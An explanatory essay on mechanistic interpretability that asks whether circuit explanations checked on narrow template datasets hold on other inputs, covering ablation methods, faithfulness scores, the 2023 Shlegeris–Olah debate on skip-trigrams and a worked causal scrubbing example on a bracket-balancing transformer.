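# Do interpretability explanations checked on a narrow range of inputs hold on other inputs?

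## Explanations of neural networks and the inputs used to check them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's internal numbers, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) counts a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

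Researchers usually check an explanation on a small, uniform set of inputs, often sentences that all follow one template. An explanation that passes this check can still fail on other inputs. The input distribution is the set of inputs used to study a model, together with how often each kind occurs. A narrow distribution covers a single task or template and varies far less than the model's training text.

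### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the network in terms of a residual stream, a running total at each token position. The total starts as the token's vector, and every layer adds its output to it. Because the stream is only a sum, layer 9 can use whatever layer 2 added unless a layer in between cancels it.

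Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much the current position should draw on each earlier one, then copies over a transformed version of the information there. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a head at the last word could copy the information that Mary appeared earlier. An MLP layer processes one position at a time, passing its vector through simple units called neurons, each of which produces one number. After the final layer, the model converts the stream into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Heads, neurons and MLP layers are components, meaning parts that researchers can study separately.

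Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models with at most two layers. They called the lack of MLP layers, which had proved much harder to understand, a major weakness. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses both attention and MLPs.

### From a task to a circuit

A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which of a model's components compute what, and how they together produce a behaviour. It often begins with a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the target task. Whether a subgraph counts as a circuit therefore depends on the task and on how performance is measured.

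Researchers usually start by choosing a task that the model does well. For the sentence about Mary and John, the task is indirect object identification, which means naming the person who receives something. They write a template with slots for the names, the place and the object, and fill the slots to get hundreds of prompts. They pair each prompt with a counterpart in which some detail is changed so that the answer changes too. For every connection in the model, an algorithm then estimates how much the output would move if the connection's value were replaced with its value from the counterpart. It averages these estimates over the dataset and keeps the highest-scoring connections. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) gives the common stopping rule, which is to take the smallest set of connections that reaches a target score, generally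 80% or more, on held-out prompts. GPT-2 small, an often-studied model with 124 million parameters, has on the order of ten thousand connections to choose from, and Llama 3.1 8B has about a million.

Held-out prompts normally come from the same templates as the rest, so testing on them can show that a circuit depends on particular names but not that it depends on something every prompt shares. Rai and colleagues add that averaging across examples treats them all as instances of one computation, so the procedure cannot return two circuits where the model uses two mechanisms. The choice of tasks narrows the range of inputs further. Under the heading "streetlight interpretability", Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, and that attempts to explain arbitrary behaviours have gone less well.

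A circuit shows only which parts of a network perform a computation. Researchers form hypotheses about what each part does by looking at activations and running custom experiments, and they can test those hypotheses with methods such as causal scrubbing.

### Removing the rest of the network and scoring the circuit

Researchers score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, and the choice of value affects the score more than one might expect.

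Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network and may put later layers in a state they never met in training. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over some dataset. Resampling ablation runs the model on another, randomly chosen input and uses the component's activation from that run. (Many authors use a hand-made counterpart as the other input, and call the operation activation patching.)

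Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resampling ablation delete only the information in a component that varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" can change the answer from Paris to Rome. This locates the components that carry the country but not the ones that make the answer a city, because the answer to both prompts is a city.

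Miller and colleagues show that the same model on the same prompts can have two correct circuits, depending on the ablation method. They use a tiny transformer whose program they know exactly, because a compiler wrote its weights. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are an "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling ablation of this connection therefore doesn't affect the output, and the correct circuit leaves it out. Zero ablation does affect the output, so under that method the correct circuit includes the connection. For template datasets, this means a circuit can omit whatever the template holds fixed (the grammar, the length, the fact that a name comes next) even though the model still relies on it.

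The resulting score goes by the name of faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit matches what the full model does. Rai and colleagues use a common version:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures performance, typically as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit ablated as well. Suppose the logit of "Mary", the right answer, exceeds the logit of "John" by 3.0 in the full model, 0.5 in the fully ablated model, and 2.5 in the circuit. Then $f = (2.5 - 0.5)/(3.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$, so the circuit accounts for 80% of the full model's performance above the fully ablated baseline.

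$f$ can be below 0 or above 1. It exceeds 1 when a circuit scores higher than the full model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that push against the right answer. A circuit score of 3.5, for example, gives $f = 1.2$. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.95 for a circuit about a third the size of an image classifier, against 0.78 for the whole network. A circuit can also score below the baseline if it keeps components that favour the wrong answer and loses the ones that normally correct them. A circuit score of 0.2 gives $f = -0.12$. Averaging $f$ over prompts can therefore mislead. Values of 1.6 and 0 average to 0.8, which looks good although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

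### Components with several roles

Many components are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that, depending on the surrounding text, can respond to a city, a piece of program code, a date or some other proper name. This makes a narrow dataset more of a worry, because a component that does one job on those inputs may do a different job on others.

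The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so features overlap in the same components. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this in very small networks, including one that has to represent five features in two dimensions. Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If five independent features each occur on 1% of inputs, two or more occur together on only about one input in a thousand, so the overlap rarely causes a mistake. Sharkey and colleagues caution that superposition may be more a useful way of thinking than a fundamental truth about networks. Researchers have observed polysemanticity itself, in attention heads as well as neurons.

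If researchers test the neuron above only on sentences about travel, where every prompt mentions a city and none contains code, every check will support the description "detects city names", even though that description is wrong on Python code. Sparsity makes this mistake easy to make, since a feature that is rare in ordinary text may be absent from a few hundred templated sentences.

Something similar happens with larger components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. They compared how much accuracy on a task fell when they ablated its own circuit with how much it fell when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. The difference was 0.7 percentage points under one circuit discovery method and 5.4 under another. Circuits for different tasks largely consisted of the same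 MLP blocks. A researcher who had studied only one of the tasks could have mistaken those blocks for part of a mechanism specific to it. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied so much between examples that they hardly described the task as a whole.

### The same error under different weights

The effect of the input distribution on a score is simple arithmetic. Let an explanation predict the model's output correctly everywhere except on a set of inputs $A$, where it is always wrong. In the narrow distribution, $A$ makes up 1% of inputs. In a wider one it makes up 40%. The rate of disagreement between explanation and model is the share of inputs in $A$ times 1, plus the share outside $A$ times 0:

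| Distribution | Share of inputs in $A$ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.01 | 1% |
| Wider | 0.40 | 40% |

An explanation of a model can score 99% under one weighting of the inputs and 60% under another, even though neither the model nor the explanation has changed. Both scores are correct for the weighting used.

If 1% of inputs are in $A$, a researcher could still find the problem by testing enough prompts. The chance that 100 random prompts include none from $A$ is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and with 300 prompts it falls to about 5%. If $A$ has probability zero in the narrow distribution, drawing more prompts from it does not help. Two explanations that differ only on $A$ get identical scores on every test that draws its inputs from that distribution, so the scores cannot show which explanation is right.

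Pan Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general version. The theorem compares a true model with the simplified stand-in that one gets by following an explanation, and measures the error of each by a loss between 0 and some maximum. It rests on two further assumptions. On the original distribution $P$, the average losses of the two differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon_0$. And there is a region $A$ where the stand-in's loss is higher than the model's by at least $\delta$ on average. Build a new distribution that draws from $P$ with probability $1-\lambda$ and from the part of $P$ inside $A$ with probability $\lambda$. On this mixture the stand-in's loss exceeds the model's by at least

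$$\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0.$$

The bound holds because the excess loss averages at least $-\varepsilon_0$ over $P$ and at least $\delta$ over $A$. Its average over the mixture is therefore at least $-(1-\lambda)\varepsilon_0 + \lambda\delta$, which is no smaller than the bound. The example is the case where the model's own output counts as the right answer and each disagreement has a loss of 1. Then $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$, and raising the share of $A$ from 1% to 40% requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.394. The theorem guarantees an excess loss of at least 0.384, and the true value is 0.40.

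Li wrote about explanations of predictions from tabular data, such as feature-importance scores, not about circuits, but the algebra carries over. The theorem requires $A$ to have nonzero probability under $P$, since otherwise there is nothing in $A$ to draw. It also assumes that the bad region exists. Li expects one on the grounds that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. That seems too strong, because a network with redundant parts can have a shorter description that matches it exactly. In the theorem, an adversary also chooses the shift so that it lands on $A$. Only experiments can settle whether ordinary changes of wording or subject put much probability on the inputs where a given circuit fails.

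### Fresh inputs, variants of the task, and all of the training data

"Does the explanation hold on other inputs?" runs together at least three questions, and evidence on one is weak evidence on the others.

One question is whether an explanation holds on new inputs of the same kind, such as the same template with new names. Testing more prompts will answer this, but the answer is not always obvious in advance. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of a dataset, for three standard tasks and three models. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56. It was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, but the paraphrase figure leaves out one of the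 three tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the others. These numbers measure how stable the discovery procedure is. They do not directly show whether one fixed circuit keeps working, and circuits that share few connections may still do the same computation.

Researchers also test whether an explanation holds on variants of the task, where details of the inputs change but a person would still call it the same task. Rai and colleagues, for example, use three people instead of two, passive sentences instead of active ones, and single letters instead of names. The natural check is a transfer test, which takes a circuit found on one set of inputs and scores it on another. If the circuit scores poorly, the explanation may have been wrong from the start in a way the first dataset didn't reveal, or it may have been right about the first dataset while the model uses other parts to handle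 the variant.

The most demanding test of an explanation is whether it holds over the whole training distribution, meaning that the component plays the described role wherever it is active. A phrase like "this head copies names" suggests that it does, but results on a template dataset cannot support that claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that an ablation result supports a claim about the ablation's average effect on the tested prompts, and that any broader claim needs further evidence or stated assumptions. They also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. One recurring pattern was describing a finding from a single distribution in general terms. They attribute these problems more to the field's unsettled vocabulary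 than to the findings themselves. If a set of heads behaves differently on Python code, that contradicts an unqualified claim about what the heads do, but not a claim limited to "sentences of this form".

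## The 2023 dispute over whether explanations should depend on the data

In 2023 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a post on the Alignment Forum disputing a claim about one-layer transformers, which are among the simplest transformers. Chris Olah of Anthropic, who had drafted the paper containing the claim, replied in the comments. The exchange broadened into a disagreement over whether researchers can explain a network without reference to the inputs it receives.

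### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

These models have one layer of attention heads and no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues described each as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. A bigram rule predicts the next token from the current one alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A skip-trigram rule also uses one earlier token, at any distance. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the rule predicts "mind". Elhage and colleagues write this pattern as "keep … in mind".

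On this view each head amounts to two tables. One gives a score for every pair of current and earlier tokens, which determines how strongly the head attends to (draws on) the earlier token. The other gives the effect of attending to an earlier token on the logit of each possible next token. Researchers can compute both tables by multiplying weight matrices, without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues concluded that this put the model in a form where "all parameters are contextualized and understandable", and that one could read the skip-trigrams directly from the tables. They compared the result to a giant linear regression, in that the algorithm was clear but there were far too many numbers for anyone to hold in mind.

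The formula for a head shows where the trouble lies. Let $q$ be the current token and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the tokens so far, including $q$. The head adds to the logit of a possible next token $z$ the amount

$$\sum_{j} a_j\, v(t_j, z), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s(q,\,t_j)}}{\sum_k e^{s(q,\,t_k)}},$$

where $s$ and $v$ are the two tables and $a_j$ is the attention to token $j$. If $a_j$ depended only on $q$ and $t_j$, every term would be a skip-trigram and the head would be their sum. But the denominator contains the scores of all the other tokens too. The attention weights add up to 1, so a token with a high score takes attention away from the rest. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a footnote and don't take it further.

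### Four strings that skip-trigrams cannot predict

Shlegeris's counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three letters and has to predict the fourth. The fourth letter is T if the first letter is A or the second is D, but not both, and F otherwise. This function is called exclusive or (XOR).

No single earlier letter helps. Of the two strings that start with A, one ends in T and the other in F, and the same goes for B, C and D. Adding up the evidence from several letters doesn't help either. Suppose that the model's preference for T (the logit of T minus the logit of F) were a sum of skip-trigram effects. It would consist of a constant $b$, since the current letter is always Q, plus a term $u$ for the first letter and a term $w$ for the second. Getting all four strings right would require

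$$b + u_A + w_C > 0, \qquad b + u_B + w_D > 0,$$
$$b + u_A + w_D < 0, \qquad b + u_B + w_C < 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that $2b + u_A + u_B + w_C + w_D$ is positive. Adding the two in the second line shows that the same quantity is negative. So no choice of numbers works. (Shlegeris gets there by way of the standard result that a linear classifier cannot learn XOR.)

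A one-layer transformer with two heads can do it. Both heads attend from Q to earlier positions. The scores below use 10 for "high" and −10 for "low", which is extreme enough.

| Earlier letter | Head 1: score | Head 1: effect | Head 2: score | Head 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | none | 10 | none |
| B | 10 | none | −10 | none |
| C | 0 | favours T | 0 | favours F |
| D | 0 | favours F | 0 | favours T |
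| Q | −10 | none | −10 | none |

On ACQ, no letter scores higher than C in head 1, so C gets 99.99% of that head's attention and the head pushes the prediction towards T. Head 2 attends almost entirely to A, which has no effect, so the model correctly predicts T. On BCQ the heads swap roles. Head 1 attends almost entirely to B, with about 0.005% of its attention on C, while head 2 attends to C and pushes the prediction towards F. The strings with D work the same way. In each case the first letter determines which head is active, although neither head has a rule that includes both the first letter and the answer.

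C decides the answer in half of the strings, but it looks irrelevant if a researcher reads these tables one row at a time. Head 1 appears to contain the skip-trigram "C … Q T" and head 2 the skip-trigram "C … Q F". Both have a score of 0 and they point in opposite directions, so they cancel when added together. The effect of C's row depends on the rows for A and B.

A longer pattern, with two earlier letters, would handle these four strings, but Shlegeris argues that for any fixed pattern length there are similar tasks that one-layer transformers can express and sums of patterns of that length cannot. He also expected ordinary training to find the two-headed solution easily, so he did not consider it an unusual case.

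### From other weights to the data

Shlegeris also claimed that even if a model only applies skip-trigrams to the text it is given, a researcher can't tell which ones from its weights alone. This claim matters more for explanations checked on narrow inputs. Head 1 by itself, for example, applies two rules on strings that start with A (C gives T, and D gives F) and does practically nothing on strings that start with B. A researcher who only had strings starting with A would see just the two rules.

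Shlegeris's more realistic example is a hypothetical head that attends to nouns in news articles and makes related nouns more likely. Some of its associations would be bad predictions in Python source code, where the same words can occur. The head might avoid these predictions by attending strongly to Python keywords and adding nothing to the output when they are present. Someone who read the noun associations from the weights would miss that the head suppresses them in Python files. Shlegeris didn't claim to have found such a head, but he argued that researchers shouldn't assume without checking that none exist.

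This made him "quite skeptical" of hopes to eventually understand models without reference to their input distribution, because their internals seemed to him closely tied to facts about that distribution. He thought alignment work should accept this dependence instead of fighting it.

The post had only an informal answer to how far real models depart from skip-trigrams. Participants in a Redwood research programme had looked at trained models and found the description somewhat accurate but not excellent. Shlegeris said he had no idea whether the approximation was useful in practice. Another commenter thought one-layer models clearly do other things too, such as letting an association fade with distance or using tokens like "yield" and "return" to recognise code. The commenter was unsure how much this would matter.

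Some evidence suggests that it did matter for later work. Anthropic had built a toy model to study superposition among attention heads, training it on skip-trigrams that share an earlier token but require different predictions depending on the current one. A single head cannot distinguish these, because its output depends only on the earlier token. According to *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Anthropic later found that two heads in a simpler version were jointly computing a conditional on the earlier token. A commenter on that post speculated that the researchers had gone wrong because they kept thinking of the model as a set of skip-trigrams. This is only one person's explanation, but it fits the four-string example, where the model's algorithm is simple and looks confusing only when broken into skip-trigrams.

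### Olah's reply

Olah accepted the example. He wrote that he had known skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realised that the competition could produce this behaviour. He denied having meant the stronger claim, explaining that the paper used "independent" to describe separate heads, each with its own skip-trigram model, and not the rules within a head. He still considered skip-trigrams the natural units of a one-layer model, provided that one remembers there may be "second order interactions" between them. That phrase understates the problem in the four-string model, where the individual rules carry no information about the answer and only their interaction determines it.

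On the general question he objected to Shlegeris's conclusion because of what he wants explanations for. The thing he fundamentally cares about is whether models will be safe out of distribution, on inputs unlike those they were trained on. An explanation tied to one distribution, and especially a narrow one, does less to answer that. He named explanations that hold narrowly and then break as one of his biggest worries for interpretability. They worried him much more than global explanations that are incomplete, and he gave this as a large part of his reason for studying mechanisms instead of looking for correlations. (He also had a bad experience to point to: an informal study of arithmetic in a language model, whose conclusions fell apart on wider text.)

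Another comment by Olah, on Anthropic's safety strategy, helps explain the priority. He wrote that in many of the most pessimistic scenarios, easy safety techniques appear to work and then fail in subtle or abrupt ways. He described mechanistic interpretability as a high-risk, high-reward bet on being able to recognise such situations. An explanation that holds only where the model already behaves well would be of little use for recognising them.

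### Binding affinities and lists of what blocks what

Olah used an analogy with proteins to show the kind of explanation he wanted instead. Proteins differ in how readily they bind to one another, and when two compete for the same partner, the one with the much higher affinity blocks the other. Olah's "global story" of such a system is a table of all the binding affinities, plus the rule that the stronger binder outcompetes the weaker. His "on-distribution story" is a list of which proteins block which others in practice. The list puts the facts that usually matter up front. With the table, the reader has to work through more possibilities but can also predict what happens in strange conditions.

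The attention formula works in much the same way, so the difference can be calculated. If B has a score of 3 instead of 10 in head 1, C gets about 5% of the attention on BCQ and B gets nearly all the rest. "B blocks C" is a fair summary for all strings of this kind. But in a longer text with one B and sixty Cs, the Cs together get $60/(60 + e^3)$ of the attention, or about 75%, and the summary is wrong. The score table with the attention formula gives the right figure in both cases. With the original score of 10, the sixty Cs would get only about 0.3%, so two heads can fit the same list on short strings and behave quite differently on long ones.

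Olah suggested that one should be able to "bind" a global account to a distribution. Given the affinities and a list of which chemicals will be present together, one can work out which will block which. One can't work out the affinities from the blocking, since many different sets of affinities would produce the same result. This is probably his best argument for preferring the global account where one can get it, since the researcher can derive a new on-distribution account from it whenever the inputs change.

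### Why Olah still wanted the data

He did not propose ignoring the data, since anyone reverse engineering an ordinary program would want to watch it run. He guessed that understanding even a small network might be comparable to reverse engineering a compiled Linux kernel without knowing anything about operating systems.

He also saw a deeper use for the data, which was to distinguish a network's useful behavior from its "bugs or quirks". Elhage and colleagues had found a class of these bugs in their one-layer models. A head that attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" can help to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But it adds the same thing to the output from either word, so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They saw this often, and thought it was probably a good tradeoff for the model overall. An impartial description of the mechanism in the weights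 would include "keep … in bay" as a skip-trigram like any other. Recognizing it as a mistake requires knowledge of English or of the training text.

Analyzing a model on a particular distribution of inputs could detect such bugs automatically, or leave them out, particularly where other heads compensate for them. Olah noted that the explanation gets simpler but may stop holding outside that distribution. This could be a serious problem for safety, since an unusual input may trigger a quirk that has no effect on ordinary text.

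His largest concession was that he was "reluctantly okay" with building some parts of an explanation on the full training distribution, if there was a compelling theoretical argument that the distribution captures everything relevant and that the result will generalise. He added that his concerns might be misplaced and that he was glad others were trying different approaches.

### How much the counterexample proves

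The four strings show that one can't interpret each weight on its own, but they don't show that one needs the data. Someone who has both heads' complete tables and the attention formula can predict the output on any string, including strings outside the language, without knowing how often any of them occurs. A single row isn't enough because the prediction also depends on the other rows. Similarly, in the Python example, the high scores for Python keywords are in the weights, and a researcher who examined the whole head and considered competition could find them.

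In *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, Wen and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that process strings of nested brackets. They proved that a layer's attention pattern can be close to random while the network still performs the task, and found that standard training produces very different solutions to the same task. They concluded that claims based on inspecting single heads or weight matrices can mislead. This is a strong reason to consider the network as a whole, but both sides could accept that, so the result supports Shlegeris less than it first appears to.

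To conclude that explanations should depend on the data, Shlegeris also needs a premise about size. A commenter noted that a transformer computes some function whatever the data, and asked whether the idea was that this function is complicated but the data allow a simpler description. That seems the best reading of his position, and the size of the tables that Elhage and colleagues compute supports it. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. A model with twelve heads has two such tables per head, so about 60 billion entries, even before considering how the entries compete. Most of the possible combinations never occur in real text, and knowing which ones do makes a summary feasible.

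*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) goes further and builds the explanation from the data, approximating transformer predictions with rules based on the statistics of short token sequences in the training data. One result was a way to detect overfitting during training without a held-out dataset. Unlike a circuit, these rules describe the model's predictions rather than its components, and by construction they depend on one particular body of text.

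Olah's position depends on global accounts being available for models that matter, and that was far from established. For one-layer attention-only models the formula is exact, so the account holds on all inputs. But MLP layers make up two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues had no comparable tables for them. Without a derivation from the weights, a researcher has to support a global claim by testing it on inputs, which always come from some distribution. These tests can show only that the claim has held on every input tried so far. More varied inputs make the evidence stronger, but the result is still not what Olah meant by a global story.

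### What would tell the two positions apart

Shlegeris and Olah hardly disagree about narrow distributions. Shlegeris argued against leaving the distribution out of explanations, but in his own example, a researcher who studied the noun head only on news articles would never see it switch off. His argument therefore requires data about as varied as the text the model was trained on. Olah accepted such data as a basis for some explanations, under certain conditions. So when an explanation built from one template fails on another, as in the transfer tests that Rai and colleagues used, the failure is evidence against relying on a single template and doesn't support either man's general view.

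Olah and Shlegeris disagree about inputs that the training data don't cover. Suppose researchers explain the same component twice, once by summarising what it does across the training distribution and once by deriving its behaviour from the weights. They then write down what each explanation predicts for inputs unlike anything in training. Olah should expect the explanation derived from the weights to predict better. If it did no better, or if nobody could produce it for a model of realistic size, then explanations in terms of the data would be the best available and Shlegeris's advice would stand. One-layer models would be an easy place to start, because their exact formula is known. A researcher could measure how much of a trained model's performance a plain sum of skip-trigrams recovers, then add competition for attention to the explanation and see whether this recovers more additional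 performance on ordinary text or on text of a kind the model never saw.

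## Causal scrubbing, worked through on a bracket classifier

Measuring how much performance an explanation recovers requires turning the explanation into an experiment. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Shlegeris and seven colleagues, proposed a general way to do this the year before the exchange with Olah. Causal scrubbing tests claims about which components matter and what they compute, whereas ablating everything outside a circuit tests only claims about which components matter. It makes all the activation swaps that should be harmless if the explanation is true, then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

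### Two graphs and a map

The method explains the average of a function $f$ over a dataset $D$. Usually $f$ is the model followed by its loss, a number that is low when the prediction is good, so the goal is to explain why the model gets a low loss on $D$. What is being explained therefore depends on the dataset.

A hypothesis $h = (G, I, c)$ has three parts:

- $G$ is the model drawn as a computational graph. Each node is a computation, and arrows connect it to the nodes that use its result. Researchers may redraw the model (splitting a sum into its terms, for example, or merging several steps) as long as $G$ gives the same output as $f$ on every input.
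- $I$ is the interpretation, usually a much smaller graph. Its nodes compute things a person can understand, such as "the first number is above 3".
- $c$ maps each node of $I$ to a different node of $G$. Wherever $I$ has an arrow, $G$ must have the corresponding one.

The map $c$ only pairs up nodes, so a researcher can propose that an attention head represents "the first number is above 3" without knowing how the head's activation encodes this. This makes the test weaker, because causal scrubbing checks only that inputs with the same value at a node of $I$ are interchangeable at the matching node of $G$. Any part of $G$ that $c$ leaves out counts as unimportant for the behaviour.

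### The algorithm

The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. It draws a random reference input from $D$, then looks at each node of $G$ that feeds into the output. If the node has a counterpart in $I$, the algorithm draws a new input on which the counterpart has the same value as on the reference, and the node must take its activation from that new input. If it has no counterpart, its activation comes from a completely random input. The algorithm then does the same for the nodes feeding into each important node, with the newly drawn input as the reference, and so on down to the model's input. In short pseudocode, where a node's parents are the nodes that feed into it:

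```
scrub(q, ref):                    # q: node of I, ref: input from D
    p = c(q)                      # matching node of G
    if p is the input node: return ref
    other = random input from D
    for each parent of p:
        if it matches a parent r of q:
            new = random input from D where r(new) = r(ref)
            value = scrub(r, new)
        else:
            value = the parent's activation on other
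    return p computed from these values
```

We run `scrub` on the output node for many random references and average the results to get the scrubbed expectation, $E_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, D)$. If the hypothesis is right, this should be close to the ordinary average of $f$ over $D$.

All the unimportant parents of one node share a single random input. Otherwise the result would depend on arbitrary choices about the graph, such as whether an attention layer is drawn as one node or as one node per head.

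### Is the first or the second number above 3?

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a small model that takes three numbers. Nodes A, B and C each receive the numbers and feed into node D, whose output determines the prediction. According to the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is, D represents whether at least one of them is, and C and the third number don't matter.

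Take (5,6,7) as the reference, with the label "true". The first number of (8,0,4) is also above 3, so A's activation on (8,0,4) should be as good as its activation on (5,6,7). The two inputs also agree at D. One full pass of the algorithm could go as follows:

| Node | What the new input must share | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | with (5,6,7): at least one of the first two numbers is above 3 | (8,0,4) |
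| A | with (8,0,4): the first number is above 3 | (5,6,7) |
| B | with (8,0,4): the second number is not above 3 | (9,2,1) |
| C | nothing | (1,7,3) |

The algorithm does the same inside A and B. Only the first number should matter to A, so A receives the 5 from (5,6,7) together with the second and third numbers of a random input. B receives the 2 from (9,2,1) with random first and third numbers. D then combines activations that never occurred together in a real run, and the algorithm compares the resulting prediction with the label of the original reference.

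The second number was above 3 in the reference input, but B's activation now comes from an input where the second number wasn't above 3. The hypothesis allows this swap because, under it, only the combined answer matters after D. If the real model were more confident when both numbers are above 3, the swap would change its output and the loss would probably rise. Researchers testing by hand could easily overlook such a swap, but causal scrubbing makes it automatically, along with every other kind of swap the hypothesis allows.

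### Why the swaps use activations from other inputs

Researchers could also test whether a component matters by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argue in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the same work, that these tests answer a slightly different question. When researchers call a component unimportant for a task, they usually mean that its activation carries no information the task needs, not that the model would work without it. Swapping in an activation from a random other input tests this, because the new activation has the usual properties of that component's activations but no connection to the right answer for the current input.

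The draft gives three objections to zero and mean ablation. First, the component may never be zero, or equal to its average, in practice. Second, either method can change the score by accident. If a model happens to give larger answers when a component is set to its average, mean ablation will look harmful on data where the model already guesses too high, and helpful where it guesses too low. Third, both methods remove variation that the model may depend on. The draft describes a hypothetical model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but learned during training to fall back on M3 whenever M2 is switched off. Setting M2 to zero triggers the fallback and makes M2 look useless, while resampling M2 would hurt performance.

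These are good reasons if the aim is to explain the model on $D$. For testing whether an explanation holds on other inputs, resampling has the drawback Miller and colleagues described, because it preserves everything the inputs have in common.

### Loss recovered

The team reports the result as loss recovered, the share of the model's performance, above a baseline, that survives scrubbing:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

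$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the original model, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after all the swaps. For the baseline, $L_{\text{shuffled}}$, the researchers pair the model's outputs with the labels of random other inputs, which gives the loss under the trivial hypothesis that the output is unrelated to the input. The formula has the same form as the faithfulness score for circuits and can also go below 0 or above 1. Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

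### Three claims about balanced brackets

The team's first real test of causal scrubbing used a transformer that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 round brackets is balanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. Heads can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, and the model gives its answer at a marker placed before the first bracket.

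From earlier, unpublished work on this model, the researchers believed it used roughly the following algorithm. The algorithm reads the sequence from right to left, adding 1 at each ")" and subtracting 1 at each "(". The running total is the nesting depth. The sequence is balanced if the depth never goes below zero and ends at zero. The sequence `())(` has equal numbers of both brackets, but it fails because its rightmost bracket takes the depth to −1. They thought the model worked with proportions instead of totals. At each position, head 0.0 computes the share of opening brackets from there to the end. A share above one half means that the depth is negative.

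They made three claims about how the model implements this:

1. Only heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 both test whether the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with "(". Head 2.1 tests whether the depth ever goes below zero.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on the position of the first bracket. There they pick up the overall share of opening brackets, which head 0.0 has computed, and whether the first bracket is "(".
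3. Head 2.1 depends on all positions, and what matters at each is whether the depth there is negative.

The residual stream is a sum, so the researchers tested claim 1 by splitting its final value into four terms, one for each of the three heads and one for everything else. They took the terms for heads 1.0 and 2.0 from two other sequences that agreed with the reference on the equal-numbers-and-start test. They took the term for head 2.1 from a sequence that agreed on the depth test, and the remaining term from a random sequence. They then added splits for claims 2 and 3.

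| What the researchers tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

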